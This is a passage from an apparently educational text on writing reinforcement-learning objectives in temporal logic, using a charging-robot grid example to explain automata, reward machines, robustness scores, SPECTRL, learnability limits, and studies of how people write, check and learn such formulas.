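A limit on average cost let the charging robot choose at random between taking the shortcut and staying put, because the limit applied to many runs together. The designer wants the robot to charge in every run without touching lava or charging while wet. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, lets the designer specify this requirement and have an algorithm produce the training signal.

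### The charging task as a formula

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977, and engineers first used it to verify that systems behave as intended. A formula starts from basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is on lava". It joins them with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), and with words about time:

- G p, "always": p is true at every step.
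- F p, "eventually": p is true at some step.
- p U q, "until": q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.
- p W q, "weak until": the same, except that q may never become true, in which case p has to stay true forever.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) give some textbook control problems as examples in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Balancing a pole on a cart is written as G up, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there as F G up.

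The charging task takes three parts, one for each requirement:

F charge ∧ G ¬lava ∧ G(water → (¬charge W dry))

Here "dry" means the robot is on the drying tile. The first part requires the robot to charge at some point, and the second forbids lava at every step. Under the third, a robot that steps in water must not charge until it has visited the drying tile. The outer G applies this rule each time the robot gets wet.

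The third part uses W because a robot that gets wet and never charges hasn't broken the rule against charging while wet. With U, that robot would have to visit the drying tile anyway. In the full formula the choice makes no difference, since F charge already requires the robot to charge. But with W, each part states one requirement, so a designer can delete F charge without changing what the drying rule means.

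### Turning the formula into an automaton

A training program has to judge a run while it is still going on, so it needs a record of which parts of the formula the robot has met or broken. An automaton is a small machine whose states keep that record. For the charging task, four states are enough:

| State | Meaning | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | not charged, no need to dry off | water: Wet; charger: Done; lava: Failed |
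| Wet | not charged, has to dry off first | drying tile: Dry; charger: Failed; lava: Failed |
| Done | charged without breaking a rule | none, the run is over |
| Failed | touched lava or charged wet | stays Failed |

On any other tile, the state doesn't change. Dry and Wet are the two values of the wet bit. If charging didn't end the run, the robot could still touch lava afterwards, so Done would need further states of its own.

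The next step is to pair the automaton with the map. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a product construction. The robot's state becomes a pair (s, u), where s is its tile and u is the state of the automaton. When the robot moves to a new tile s′, the pair becomes (s′, u′), with

u′ = δ(u, L(s′))

L(s′) lists the basic statements that are true on the new tile, and δ is the table above. A robot that gets wet, dries off and charges goes through (water, Wet), (floor, Wet), (drying tile, Dry), (floor, Dry) and (charger, Done). If it skips the drying tile, it ends at (charger, Failed). The program doesn't need the wind strength, because the simulator supplies the new tile and the table supplies the second part of each pair.

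An eight-by-eight grid has 64 tiles and therefore 256 pairs. The position no longer matters in Done or Failed, so 130 states are enough.

Finally, the program gives a reward of 1 for entering Done and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Every run then returns 1 or 0, and the average return of a policy is the probability that it satisfies the formula. In the strong wind that made every fixed penalty fail, with a 40% chance of lava on the 14-step detour, the policies score as follows:

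| Policy | Probability of satisfying the formula |
|---|---|
| Detour | 0.6 |
| Shortcut | 0 |
| Staying put | 0 |
| Tossing a coin between the last two | 0 |

The detour now scores higher than the shortcut, and the designer hasn't chosen a weight. In the composite reward, the 10 for charging offset the shortcut's penalty for touching lava. Here, charging earns nothing once the robot has touched lava. Constraints as Terminations produced the detour for much the same reason.

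### A safe failure and a burnt robot

Now suppose the wind blows the robot into lava on 99% of detours. The robot takes the detour anyway, because the detour satisfies the formula on 1% of runs and staying put never does. A run either satisfies the formula or fails it, so never leaving the starting tile counts as the same failure as touching lava. Once the robot has touched lava, it also has no reason to avoid touching it again, because the run has already failed.

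The designer could add a limit, such as entering lava on at most 5% of runs, and maximize the probability of success within it. (*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) also combines automata with constraints.) But if the limit applies to the average over runs, the best policy may again choose at random. If the detour has a 40% chance of ending in lava, the best policy takes it on one run in eight and stays put on the rest.

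Another option is to set a price. Let success score 1, a safe failure 0 and a run that touches lava −c. The detour then beats staying put if

(1 − q) − qc > 0, so q < 1 / (1 + c)

The shortcut always scores −c, so the robot never takes it. With c = 9, the robot sets out only if the chance of lava is below 10%. The value c is still a weight, but the designer can choose it without knowing the map. Unlike the penalty in the composite reward, it doesn't depend on the length of the detour or the discount factor.

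### Ranking the requirements

Many designers want to specify only the order of importance of the requirements, not how much more one matters than another. They know, for example, that avoiding lava matters more than charging, and that charging matters more than a smooth ride.

In 2019, Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks for self-driving cars, which order requirements by priority. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) describes rulebooks as a way to evaluate the behaviour a planner proposes, and mentions that a car has more than 200 rules to consider.

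For the charging robot, such a ranking puts a safe run with charging first, a safe run without charging second and any run with lava last, so it distinguishes the two kinds of failure. It doesn't determine whether the robot should set out in a wind, however, because every positive penalty c for touching lava gives the same ranking. If the designer instead ranks policies by their probability of touching lava and uses charging only to break ties, the robot stays put in any wind, as it did when the penalty was very large.

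Berducci and colleagues turn a ranking into a reward. They sort requirements into safety, target and comfort, and score each one in every state. A safety score S is 1 or 0. The target score T and the comfort scores C₁, C₂ and so on run from 0 at the largest violation to 1 when the robot meets the requirement. With one safety requirement, the scores combine into a potential:

Ψ = S + S × T + S × T × (C₁ + C₂ + …)

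Each score counts only to the extent that the robot meets the requirements ranked above it. In lava, S is 0 and so are all the other scores. At each step, the robot receives the change in Ψ, plus 1 if it is at the target. Breaking a safety rule ends the run.

Without comfort or discounting, and with T equal to 0 where the charging robot starts, Ψ is 1 at the start, 2 at the charger and 0 in lava. The return is 1 + (2 − 1) = 2 for charging, −1 for touching lava and 0 for staying put. The robot sets out if 2(1 − q) > q, which means q is below two thirds, so it takes the detour at q = 0.4 and stays put at q = 0.99.

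That seems sensible, but nobody chose the figure of two thirds. It follows from giving each rank a value of 1, and it also depends on how the run ends. If the program resets the potential to 0 at the end, which potential-based shaping requires for its guarantee to hold, then touching lava and running out of time both return −1, charging returns 0, and the robot again sets out in any wind.

Berducci and colleagues tested their reward on five simulated tasks. The table shows how often the trained policies met both the safety and the target requirements:

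| Task | Experts' shaped reward | Weighted sum, safety weighted most | Ranked requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 74% | 75% | 73% |
| Following another car | 97% | 81% | 99% |
| Landing a spacecraft near an obstacle | 72% | 91% | 91% |
| Two-legged walking, flat ground | 99% | 43% | 96% |
| Two-legged walking, holes and obstacles | 29% | 3% | 85% |

Ranking was either the best method or within three percentage points of the best on every task. The weighted sum did as well as ranking on two tasks but badly on the walking tasks. The researchers tried only two sets of weights, so a longer search might have improved its results.

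Within a rank, the scores are still added with equal weights, and a policy can still neglect one requirement in favor of others. When the researchers added comfort requirements to the driving task, the car's control was smooth 70% of the time, up from 32%, and it stayed below the maximum speed 99% of the time, up from 36%. But it stayed above the minimum speed only 48% of the time, down from 89%. The researchers also ran the driving policies on model race cars as a demonstration.

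### Reward machines

A reward of 1 for entering Done is as sparse as any other success signal. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) addresses this with a simulator that can calculate how a small change in the robot's actions changes the outcome. Other methods get more feedback from the formula itself.

The four-state automaton becomes a reward machine when each move is given a reward, here 1 for the move into Done and 0 for the rest. A learning algorithm usually treats the reward function as a black box that returns numbers. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) point out that somebody had to program that function, so the algorithm could be given the code, and they use that access in several ways.

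One remedy is to also learn from what would have happened if the robot's memory had been different. If a dry robot moves from a neighbouring tile onto the charger and receives a reward of 1, the program can look up the result of the same move for a wet robot, which is the state Failed and a reward of 0, and train on both cases. With ten independent rules, each with its own bit of memory, one move can provide up to 1,024 training examples. This partly makes up for the extra experience that a large memory requires. It works only if the learning algorithm can use experience that its current policy didn't produce, and if the memory doesn't affect how the robot moves. For example, if wet wheels slip, the lookup gives the wrong next tile.

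Another approach is to split the task into skills, one for each move through the machine, such as "get from Wet to Dry". Each skill is easier to learn than the whole task, but a skill that ignores what comes next can make the whole task take longer. Suppose one drying tile is 2 steps away and 12 from the charger, and another is 4 steps away and 3 from the charger. A robot that has learned to dry off as fast as possible goes to the first tile and takes 14 steps to reach the charger, when going to the second would take 7.

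In Toro Icarte and Klassen's experiments on small grids and tasks with continuous motion, agents that used the reward machine's structure needed fewer samples and learned better policies.

The program can also use the machine to reward partial progress, and here a correct automaton doesn't protect the designer from the usual mistakes. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example on a grid where an agent has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag while avoiding a yellow one. Software translates the formula into an automaton with five states. The agent gets 1 for each flag that brings it closer to the accepting state, and the discount factor is 0.9. They compare three policies:

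| Policy | Progress reward | With a penalty for not progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, then out of time | 0.39 | −1.15 |
| Orange flag after 16 steps, blue after 20 | 0.34 | −1.33 |
| Straight to the yellow flag in 5 steps | 0 | −0.69 |

Only the second policy completes the task. The first gets a higher progress reward, because reaching one flag early earns more than reaching two late. If we add a penalty for every step without progress, the third policy scores highest, because reaching the yellow flag ends the run and stops the penalties.

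Kwon and colleagues fix this by adjusting the rewards during training. If the agent's success rate stays too low, the program increases the reward for getting past the point where the agent is stuck. In the example, one adjustment raises the reward for the second flag from 1 to 101. The second policy is then worth about 13.8, while the first is still worth 0.39. Like a Lagrange multiplier, the reward is a weight that the algorithm adjusts in response to failures.

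### Scoring how well a run satisfies the formula

A different way to get a denser signal is to measure how close a run came to satisfying the formula. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, calculate a number for each run, which they call its robustness. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The rules for calculating it follow the structure of the formula:

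| Part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| distance < c | c − distance |
| not p | minus the score of p |
| p and q | the lower of the two scores |
| p or q | the higher of the two scores |
| always p | the lowest score of p at any step |
| eventually p | the highest score of p at any step |

Suppose the charging robot has to get within 0.5 metres of the charger at some point and always stay more than 0.5 metres from the lava. If it gets within 0.2 metres of the charger and passes the lava at 0.6 metres, the two requirements score 0.3 and 0.1, and the run gets the lower score, 0.1. Staying a little further from the lava would raise the run's score, but getting closer to the charger would not. Training therefore works on whichever requirement has the lowest score.

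Li and colleagues first tried this on a simulated arm with three joints. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, a carefully tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. When it had to visit three goals in order, robustness did considerably better, and the arm learned nothing useful from a reward for visiting them in the right order. But they judged all the policies by robustness, which favours the policies trained on it.

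They then trained a real Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required it never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, and to keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. Training took 800 attempts of about six seconds each, or roughly 80 minutes of movement. The robot succeeded in all ten test trials. When trained with a hand-tuned weighted sum as the reward instead, it never learned when to open the gripper.

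#### How the weights come back

The scores in that task have different units. A position is in metres, while the gripper's opening runs from 0 to 100. Suppose an arm has to bring a slice of bread within 0.05 metres of the slot and tilt it by less than 10 degrees. It is currently 0.30 metres away, with a tilt of 12 degrees:

| Unit for the tilt | Distance score | Tilt score | Training improves |
|---|---|---|---|
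| Degrees | −0.25 | −2 | the tilt |
| Radians | −0.25 | −0.035 | the distance |

When tilt is measured in degrees, the robot has no incentive to move closer until the tilt is down to 10.25 degrees, whereas in radians it moves closer first. Changing the unit multiplies the tilt score by a positive number, which doesn't change whether the score is positive, so both versions state the same task. But it does change which score is lowest, so the unit acts as a weight.

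Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's scores by hand to match the scale of the other scores, and they warn that without such rescaling a robot may work on only one part of the task.

Measuring every requirement in the same unit isn't enough either. If the charging robot stays 3 metres from the charger, its run scores −2.5. If it walks through the lava and charges, the lava requirement scores −0.5, and so does the whole run. Both runs violate the formula, but the lava run gets the higher robustness score because it misses a limit by half a metre, while the other run misses one by two and a half metres.

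Maximizing the average score can also favour a policy that sometimes violates the formula. Suppose one policy always passes the lava with 0.1 metres to spare and scores 0.1 on every run. Another scores 0.3 on nine runs in ten and gets −0.5 on the tenth, when it touches lava. Training would select the second policy because its average is 0.22, although only the first satisfies the formula every time. Maximizing the probability of acceptance would select the first.

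Li and colleagues' method did poorly in Berducci and colleagues' comparison. The policies met both the safety and the target requirements in 32% of driving laps, 12% of runs behind another car and 45% of walks on flat ground. They never met both in the lander task or on rough ground, though they were safe in over 90% of those runs. Berducci and colleagues explain that one dominant requirement can hide the others even after rescaling. They were testing a rival method, and their learning algorithm had to work with a score that arrives only at the end of a run. Still, their tasks had more requirements than most of Li and colleagues', and a robot can learn little about the other requirements from the lowest of many scores.

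### Compiling a specification into a shaped reward

Robustness on its own also gives the policy no memory. In *SPECTRL*, a tool from the University of Pennsylvania, the scores come together with an automaton. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe the language behind it, which has four constructions: achieve something, do a task while ensuring something, do one task and then another, or do either of two tasks. It has no "if", so a designer would describe the charging task by listing the acceptable ways to do it:

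(achieve charger ensuring no water, or achieve drying tile; then achieve charger ensuring no water) ensuring no lava

A compiler turns this into a task monitor, an automaton that also stores numbers, such as how close the robot has come to an obstacle so far. The policy receives the monitor's state and numbers along with the robot's position. A finished run scores the lowest of the stored numbers, as with robustness. An unfinished one gets partial credit according to the stage it reached:

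reward = α + 2C × (d − D) + B

Here α measures how close the robot came to the next stage, and C is the largest size α can have. The stage reached is d, the final stage is D, and B is a number below the score of any finished run. With C = 10, D = 2 and B = 0, the ranges are:

| Where the run ended | Reward |
|---|---|
| Before the first subtask | −50 to −30 |
| After the first subtask | −30 to −10 |
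| Finished | above 0 |

A run that gets further therefore never scores less than one that stopped earlier, and a finished run always scores higher than an unfinished one. The compiler sets the spacing between scores, so the designer doesn't have to work out the size of each bonus.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this shaping preserves the original ranking of finished runs. It also preserves the best policy when outcomes are deterministic, but may not when they are random. Suppose a robot can stop after the first subtask for a certain score of −10, or try a route that finishes with a score of 1 half the time and otherwise leaves it at −50. The route averages −24.5, so the robot stops, even though only the route can complete the task. This choice depends on the spacing between the stages' scores, so the spacing still acts as a set of weights.

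The researchers tested *SPECTRL* on a simulated point that moves in two dimensions, with limited fuel and one obstacle. The point had to visit up to five places in order. On five of the seven tasks, all five training runs reached nearly 100% success, and on the two longest, four of the five did. Training on robustness alone worked on some of the short tasks but did poorly on the three longest.

Much of that gap arises because the policies trained on robustness received only the robot's current state, with no record of where it had been. At one point on the longer routes, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already visited another place. The comparison shows that the automaton is useful, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the shaped reward. The version of *SPECTRL* without partial credit is more informative about that benefit, because it had the same automaton but could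 learn only if it completed the task by chance.

The final score still mixes units because it is the lower of a distance and an amount of fuel. A moving point is also far simpler than the legged robots studied in more recent work. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies temporal logic to the gaits of four-legged robots, and *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) starts from specifications written by a language model.

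### What a robot can learn from a finite number of attempts

With an ordinary discounted reward, some learning algorithms guarantee that, after a number of samples the designer can calculate in advance, the policy is very probably close to the best one. The number depends on the size of the problem and the precision required, but not on the unknown probabilities in the environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it.

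"Charge within 200 steps" passes this test. "Eventually charge" and "never touch lava", which are both in the charging formula, fail it because even after a million steps, a robot that hasn't charged might still do so, and one that has avoided lava might still touch it.

Their proof uses a pair of environments that a robot can't tell apart. In the example here, a charger sits behind a gate with two buttons. Each press of one button has a small probability p of opening the gate, and each press of the other has the same probability of locking it for good. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that keeps pressing the right button is certain to get in eventually, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button is certain to be locked out. Until the robot has seen the gate move during training, it can only guess which button is right, and it will be wrong half the time.

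To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For 90% confidence, that is 161 presses if p is 1%, 1,609 if p is 0.1% and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The robot doesn't know p, so no number of presses is always enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin also ran several published algorithms on this problem. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more and more samples, as the theorem predicts.

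Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for "always" formulas. Suppose the charging robot has to stay out of lava forever and can wait on either of two tiles. One is sheltered, but on the other the wind has a one-in-a-million chance per step of blowing the robot into lava. A thousand steps of practice on each tile will almost certainly look identical, but over an endless run the robot on the second tile is sure to end up in lava.

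#### Deadlines and discounting

With a deadline, such rare events stop mattering. If the robot at the gate has 200 steps and p is one in a million, even the right button opens the gate on only about 0.02% of runs, so guessing wrong lowers the robot's success rate by at most about 0.02 percentage points. If p is large enough to matter within 200 steps, the robot can also discover the event in a reasonable number of attempts.

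Discounting has a similar effect, because rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing. But it changes the task by also rewarding speed. Suppose an 8-step route satisfies the charging formula with probability 0.6 and a 14-step route does so with probability 0.9. If the reward for entering Done is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the short route has an expected return of 0.6 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.26 and the long one 0.9 × 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.21. The robot takes the short route, even though it fails 40% of the time and the long one fails only 10% of the time.

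A discount factor of 0.99 fixes this case, but the robot still chooses wrongly if the safer route is more than 40 steps longer. Alur and colleagues proved that, for "eventually" and "always", no single discounted reward makes the right policy optimal for all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. A discount factor close enough to 1 does work in any given environment, but how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the robot is trying to learn.

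Averaging the reward over an endless run instead of discounting it gives the right policy for both kinds of formula. But such averages are as fragile as the formulas themselves. In the two-tile example, a tiny error in the estimated wind can still change which tile looks better.

The theorems concern guarantees that must hold in every possible environment, so a robot may still be able to learn the charging task on an ordinary map. Yang, Littman and Carbin list earlier work that gives guarantees if the designer knows something more, such as the probability of the least likely event that can occur in the environment. In the windy detour, the robot ends up in lava on 40% of attempts, so a few dozen attempts are enough to see the danger.

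A deadline is usually the simpler choice, since simulated runs have to stop anyway. Some languages, such as signal temporal logic, require a time limit on each "always" and "eventually". *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) extends reward machines to this language. Li and colleagues avoided it because of the time limits. To have a robot put a beer in the fridge, a designer would have to say how long opening the door may take, and too short a limit could rule out a robot that is slow but able to do the job.

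A single deadline for the whole run avoids most of that guesswork, but the policy may then have to depend on how much time is left. With 10 steps left, a robot might have to take a risky 8-step route that it would have avoided earlier. With a deadline of 200 steps, the 128 combinations of tile and wetness on the eight-by-eight grid become 25,600 combinations of tile, wetness and time left.

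## Writing, checking and learning logical rules

The charging formula has no weights to tune, but somebody has to write it, and a small slip can change its meaning. Suppose the designer forgets the outer "always" in the drying rule and writes

water → (¬charge W dry)

instead of G(water → (¬charge W dry)). Without the G, the rule applies only at the first step. A robot that starts on dry floor satisfies it whatever happens later, even if it charges while wet. Software would turn this formula into an automaton without complaint, and the robot would learn to satisfy it.

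### How often people get formulas wrong

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that leaving out an "always" was the most common mistake people made when writing linear temporal logic. They began the project after two of them heard a roboticist make an error while introducing the logic at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed the error.

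Ninety students on a university logic course wrote and answered practice questions in 2020. The most revealing questions were then given to three more groups of students and researchers. The students in these groups had attended lectures on the logic and used it in assignments. The researchers had all used it before, and most worked in formal methods, the mathematical specification and verification of systems.

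| Group | Errors when translating formulas into English | Errors when writing formulas from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 also misread "until" (U) as its weak version, W. A designer who misread it the same way might write U instead of W in the drying rule, but the mistake would matter only if somebody later reused the rule for a robot that needn't charge.

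These error rates probably overstate how often people get ordinary formulas wrong, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already produced mistakes. Participants also couldn't test their formulas on examples, and some errors came from ambiguous English in the questions. For example, when a question said that a blue light "will turn on", some students required the light to be off first, which is a reasonable reading. The 28% for researchers comes from only 58 answers. Still, the formulas were short, and the people writing them had training that many robot designers lack.

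### Approving formulas that allow failure

A designer may also have to check a formula that a colleague or a program has written. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, most of whom had little or no experience of formal methods. They used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red opponents.

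Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a formula in signal temporal logic that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, whether at least one of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the formula.

On average, participants judged 45% of the formulas correctly. Half of the formulas in the study guaranteed a win, so approving every formula without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about formulas that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan.

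A designer could easily do the same with F charge ∧ G ¬lava, the charging formula without its drying rule. The designer can easily picture a dry robot walking around the lava to the charger, but nothing in the formula is a reminder that the robot might be wet.

Participants saw some of the formulas as indented English and others as decision trees. They preferred the English, but neither format made a significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols weren't the whole problem. Participants who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

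Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could easily interpret such specifications. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors. Siu and colleagues' experiment is also limited, because the participants were new to the game and had no software to help them. An engineer who knew the robot would probably do better.

Neither study compared formulas with reward functions, so they don't show which of the two people write more reliably. Booth and colleagues found that 53% of their experts submitted a reward that was wrong in at least one layout. That figure is not directly comparable to the 47% of formulas that students got wrong, because the experts' rewards had to produce the right behaviour in a simulated world, while the students' formulas only had to match a sentence. A fair comparison would give two groups the same task,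 have one write a formula and the other a reward, and then check what the trained robots did.

Some mistakes in formulas may be easier to find than a badly chosen penalty. A lava penalty of 4 works on the 8-step map and fails on the 14-step map, so the designer has to test the right map to find the problem. A drying rule without its "always" accepts wet charging on every map where the robot starts dry, so any recording of a robot that gets wet and then charges while still wet will reveal the mistake.

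### Errors that logic does not remove

The simplest error is to leave a rule out. If the charging robot knocks over a lamp on its way to the charger, it still satisfies the charging formula, because nobody wrote a rule about lamps. A reward function would also fail to penalize this if nobody included a term for it.

A designer may also write a rule that differs from the one they meant. Take the sentence "if the robot gets wet, it must visit the drying tile before charging". A plausible translation is

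F water → (¬charge U dry)

Suppose the robot visits the drying tile, then steps in water, then charges. It satisfies the formula because it visited the drying tile before charging, but it charged while wet. The English sentence, read literally, has the same flaw. People understand that the robot has to dry off after it gets wet, so they may not notice that the sentence leaves out that order.

Even a correct formula depends on correct labels. The automaton receives only a list of statements about each tile, such as "lava" or "water". Suppose the lava on the shortcut is in shadow, and the camera mistakes it for ordinary floor on 70% of crossings. The lava beside the windy detour is well lit, so the camera always recognizes it. If the camera supplies the labels for training, the shortcut appears to succeed 70% of the time and the detour 60%. The robot learns to take the shortcut, where it touches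 lava every time. Measuring the success rate with the same camera would not reveal the problem.

### What software can check

Software can find some mistakes in a formula before anyone trains a robot. For example, it can check whether the robot can satisfy the formula. On an eight-by-eight grid, the charging task has 256 combinations of tile and automaton state. A program can start at the robot's tile and follow every possible move. If no path reaches the state Done, the task is impossible on that map, perhaps because lava surrounds the only charger. If the designer used limits on average costs instead, they might learn this only from a multiplier that keeps rising during training.

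Some formulas contradict themselves on any map. One common mistake in Greenman and colleagues' study was to add an unnecessary operator, as in (G red) U ¬red. If the red light is on at the start, no run can satisfy this, because G red requires the light to stay on forever and the rest requires it to go off. (Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, but a run that starts with the light off does satisfy it.)

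The drying rule without its "always" would pass this check, since many runs satisfy it. To catch the mistake, the designer can ask for a run that breaks the drying rule but satisfies the rest of the formula. With the correct rule, the program returns a run in which the robot gets wet and then charges. Without the "always", it finds no such run for a robot that starts on dry floor, so the designer can see that the rule isn't forbidding anything.

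Example runs can help a designer notice less obvious mistakes. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous driving situations from an international standard into signal temporal logic, describes a tool called STL Debugger. A user writes a formula, looks at examples of what it means, and revises it if they don't match what the user meant. The researchers report that the tool helped them even though they had a background in logic. They didn't test this in a controlled study, but their experience fits the user studies. Greenman and colleagues think some misreadings might disappear if people had to give one run that satisfies a formula and one that doesn't. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing example runs. They suggest asking people which of several formulas is right instead of whether a single one is, because people tend to say yes.

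Formulas also make it easier to add a rule. Suppose the robot must now wipe its wheels on a mat after crossing mud. The designer writes

G(mud → (¬charge W mat))

and joins it to the charging formula with "and". The program builds a new automaton with six states instead of four. The existing rules keep their meaning, and there are no weights to rebalance. In a weighted sum, by contrast, the penalty needed for charging wet rose from 4.69 to 6.66 when there was a risk of lava on the way to the drying tile.

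The robot does have to train again, and the new rule may lower its chance of success. If the trip to the mat adds a separate 10% chance of touching lava, the success rate on the windy detour drops from 60% to 54%.

### Learning the drying rule from five demonstrations

People who have trouble writing rules could instead show the robot what to do and let a program work out the rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried this on the recharging task in a 2018 paper. Their robot already had the rules about recharging and avoiding lava, but not the drying rule. A human operator gave it five demonstrations.

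The program considers many candidate rules and calculates two numbers for each one: the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, a, and the chance that a robot moving at random would satisfy it, b. The score is

a × ln(a / b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) / (1 − b))

or 0 if the demonstrations do no better than random movement. When every demonstration satisfies the rule, this simplifies to ln(1/b). A rule therefore scores well if the demonstrator follows it consistently and a random robot seldom would. Here are some invented numbers for the charging robot:

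| Candidate rule | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random runs that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0 |
| Never touch lava | 5 of 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Charge and never touch lava | 5 of 5 | 5% | 3.00 |
| The same, and never charge while wet | 5 of 5 | 4% | 3.22 |
| The same, if one demonstrator charges while wet | 4 of 5 | 4% | 2.08 |

Each demonstration counts as separate evidence, so the program multiplies the score by the number of demonstrations and uses the result as an exponent. With five demonstrations, the small difference between 3.00 and 3.22 makes the task with the drying rule about three times as probable as the same task without it.

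The method can handle imperfect demonstrations, but the last row of the table shows that, with these numbers, a single careless one makes the drying rule about 96 times less probable than the simpler task.

Calculating b is slow because it involves all the ways a robot could move at random, and it requires a model of the environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues saved time by using the fact that some rules imply others. If a strict rule implies a looser one and the same demonstrations satisfy both, a robot moving at random can't satisfy the strict rule more often than the looser one, so the strict rule scores at least as high and the program can skip the looser one.

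With 930 candidates, the program had to calculate b only 172 times and finished in about 95 seconds. It recovered the missing drying rule exactly. The formula it found refers to past steps instead of future ones, but it forbids the same runs as the drying rule in the charging formula. It means that at every step so far, if the robot was on a charger and had ever been in water, it had not been in water since it last visited a drying tile.

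The researchers supplied a lot by hand. The robot could already recognize all four kinds of coloured tile and knew two of the three requirements. They also wrote the grammar that generated the candidate rules, and it included "since", the operator that the drying rule needs. The program had to choose among 930 rules, which is much easier than discovering from scratch that water matters and that the robot has to remember it. The experiment used only one grid and one missing rule.

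### Learning without a list of candidates

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, removed the list of candidates. Their program searches for an automaton directly, so it also has to work out what the robot needs to remember. In one of their demonstrations, the robot slips into water, goes out of its way to visit a drying tile and then carries on towards a charger. The program works roughly like this:

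1. It proposes a small automaton, such as "charge and avoid lava".
2. It calculates how a robot with that task would probably behave, and looks for places where the demonstration is surprising. Here, the trip to the drying tile is surprising because a direct path to a charger is available.
3. It picks a run that would make the demonstration less surprising if its label changed. In this case, it marks the direct path from the water to the charger as unacceptable.
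4. It proposes a new automaton that agrees with all the labels so far, and repeats the process.

The program scores each automaton by adding its size to the surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations. Lower scores are better. Suppose a robot would make the trip to the drying tile 1% of the time without the drying rule and 50% of the time with it. Adding the rule lowers the surprise from 4.61 to 0.69, so the rule is worth including if it adds less than 3.92 to the size of the automaton.

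When the program started with the requirements for charging and lava, it found a probable automaton from one incomplete demonstration in fewer than six rounds. When it started without them, it received two complete demonstrations and learned to avoid lava as well. Both automata required the robot to dry off between water and charging. They differed from the true automaton in some other cases, mostly ones that the small map and short runs made impossible to tell apart.

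Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that demonstrations can't reveal a rule if nothing in them depends on it. If the map has no lava, nobody can show that the robot should avoid lava. Designers who use demonstrations instead of writing the rules down can therefore still leave a rule out, by never showing a situation where it matters.

### Adding a description in plain language

A written description can cover situations that the demonstrations leave out. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) combined the search for automata with a language model. When they asked a model to write a complete automaton, the result seemed randomly structured and had little to do with the task. They therefore asked it simpler questions, such as whether it is acceptable to visit water and then a charger, which it could answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

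In the better of the two versions tested, the program finds two small automata that agree with everything it knows so far. It then asks the model about a sequence of tiles that one automaton accepts and the other rejects. If the model answers "unsure", the program asks about something else. Without that option, the model sometimes expressed doubt in its reasoning and then guessed. The guesses added features to the automaton that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported.

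The researchers used two demonstrations and allowed up to 32 questions per round. Without questions, the search never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one in the rounds available. It generally did better with more questions, and many runs found the true automaton. When the researchers left the drying rule out of the description, this version did almost as well, because the program could work out the rule from the demonstrations.

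Even when the description included every rule, the program needed 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton, so the model's answers weren't enough by themselves and the demonstrations still mattered. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is far weaker than current language models, so its failure to write an automaton is weak evidence about what they can do. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) starts with a specification that a language model wrote.

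But a better translator doesn't remove ambiguity from the description. The third rule in the researchers' prompt was much like the sentence about drying off before charging, which leaves out the order if taken literally. The researchers added an explanation that the robot must dry off before recharging, and a model with some common sense would probably understand it. Somebody still has to check whether it did, and Siu and colleagues' participants were very bad at checking formulas that someone else had written.

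### Writing the safety rules by hand after all

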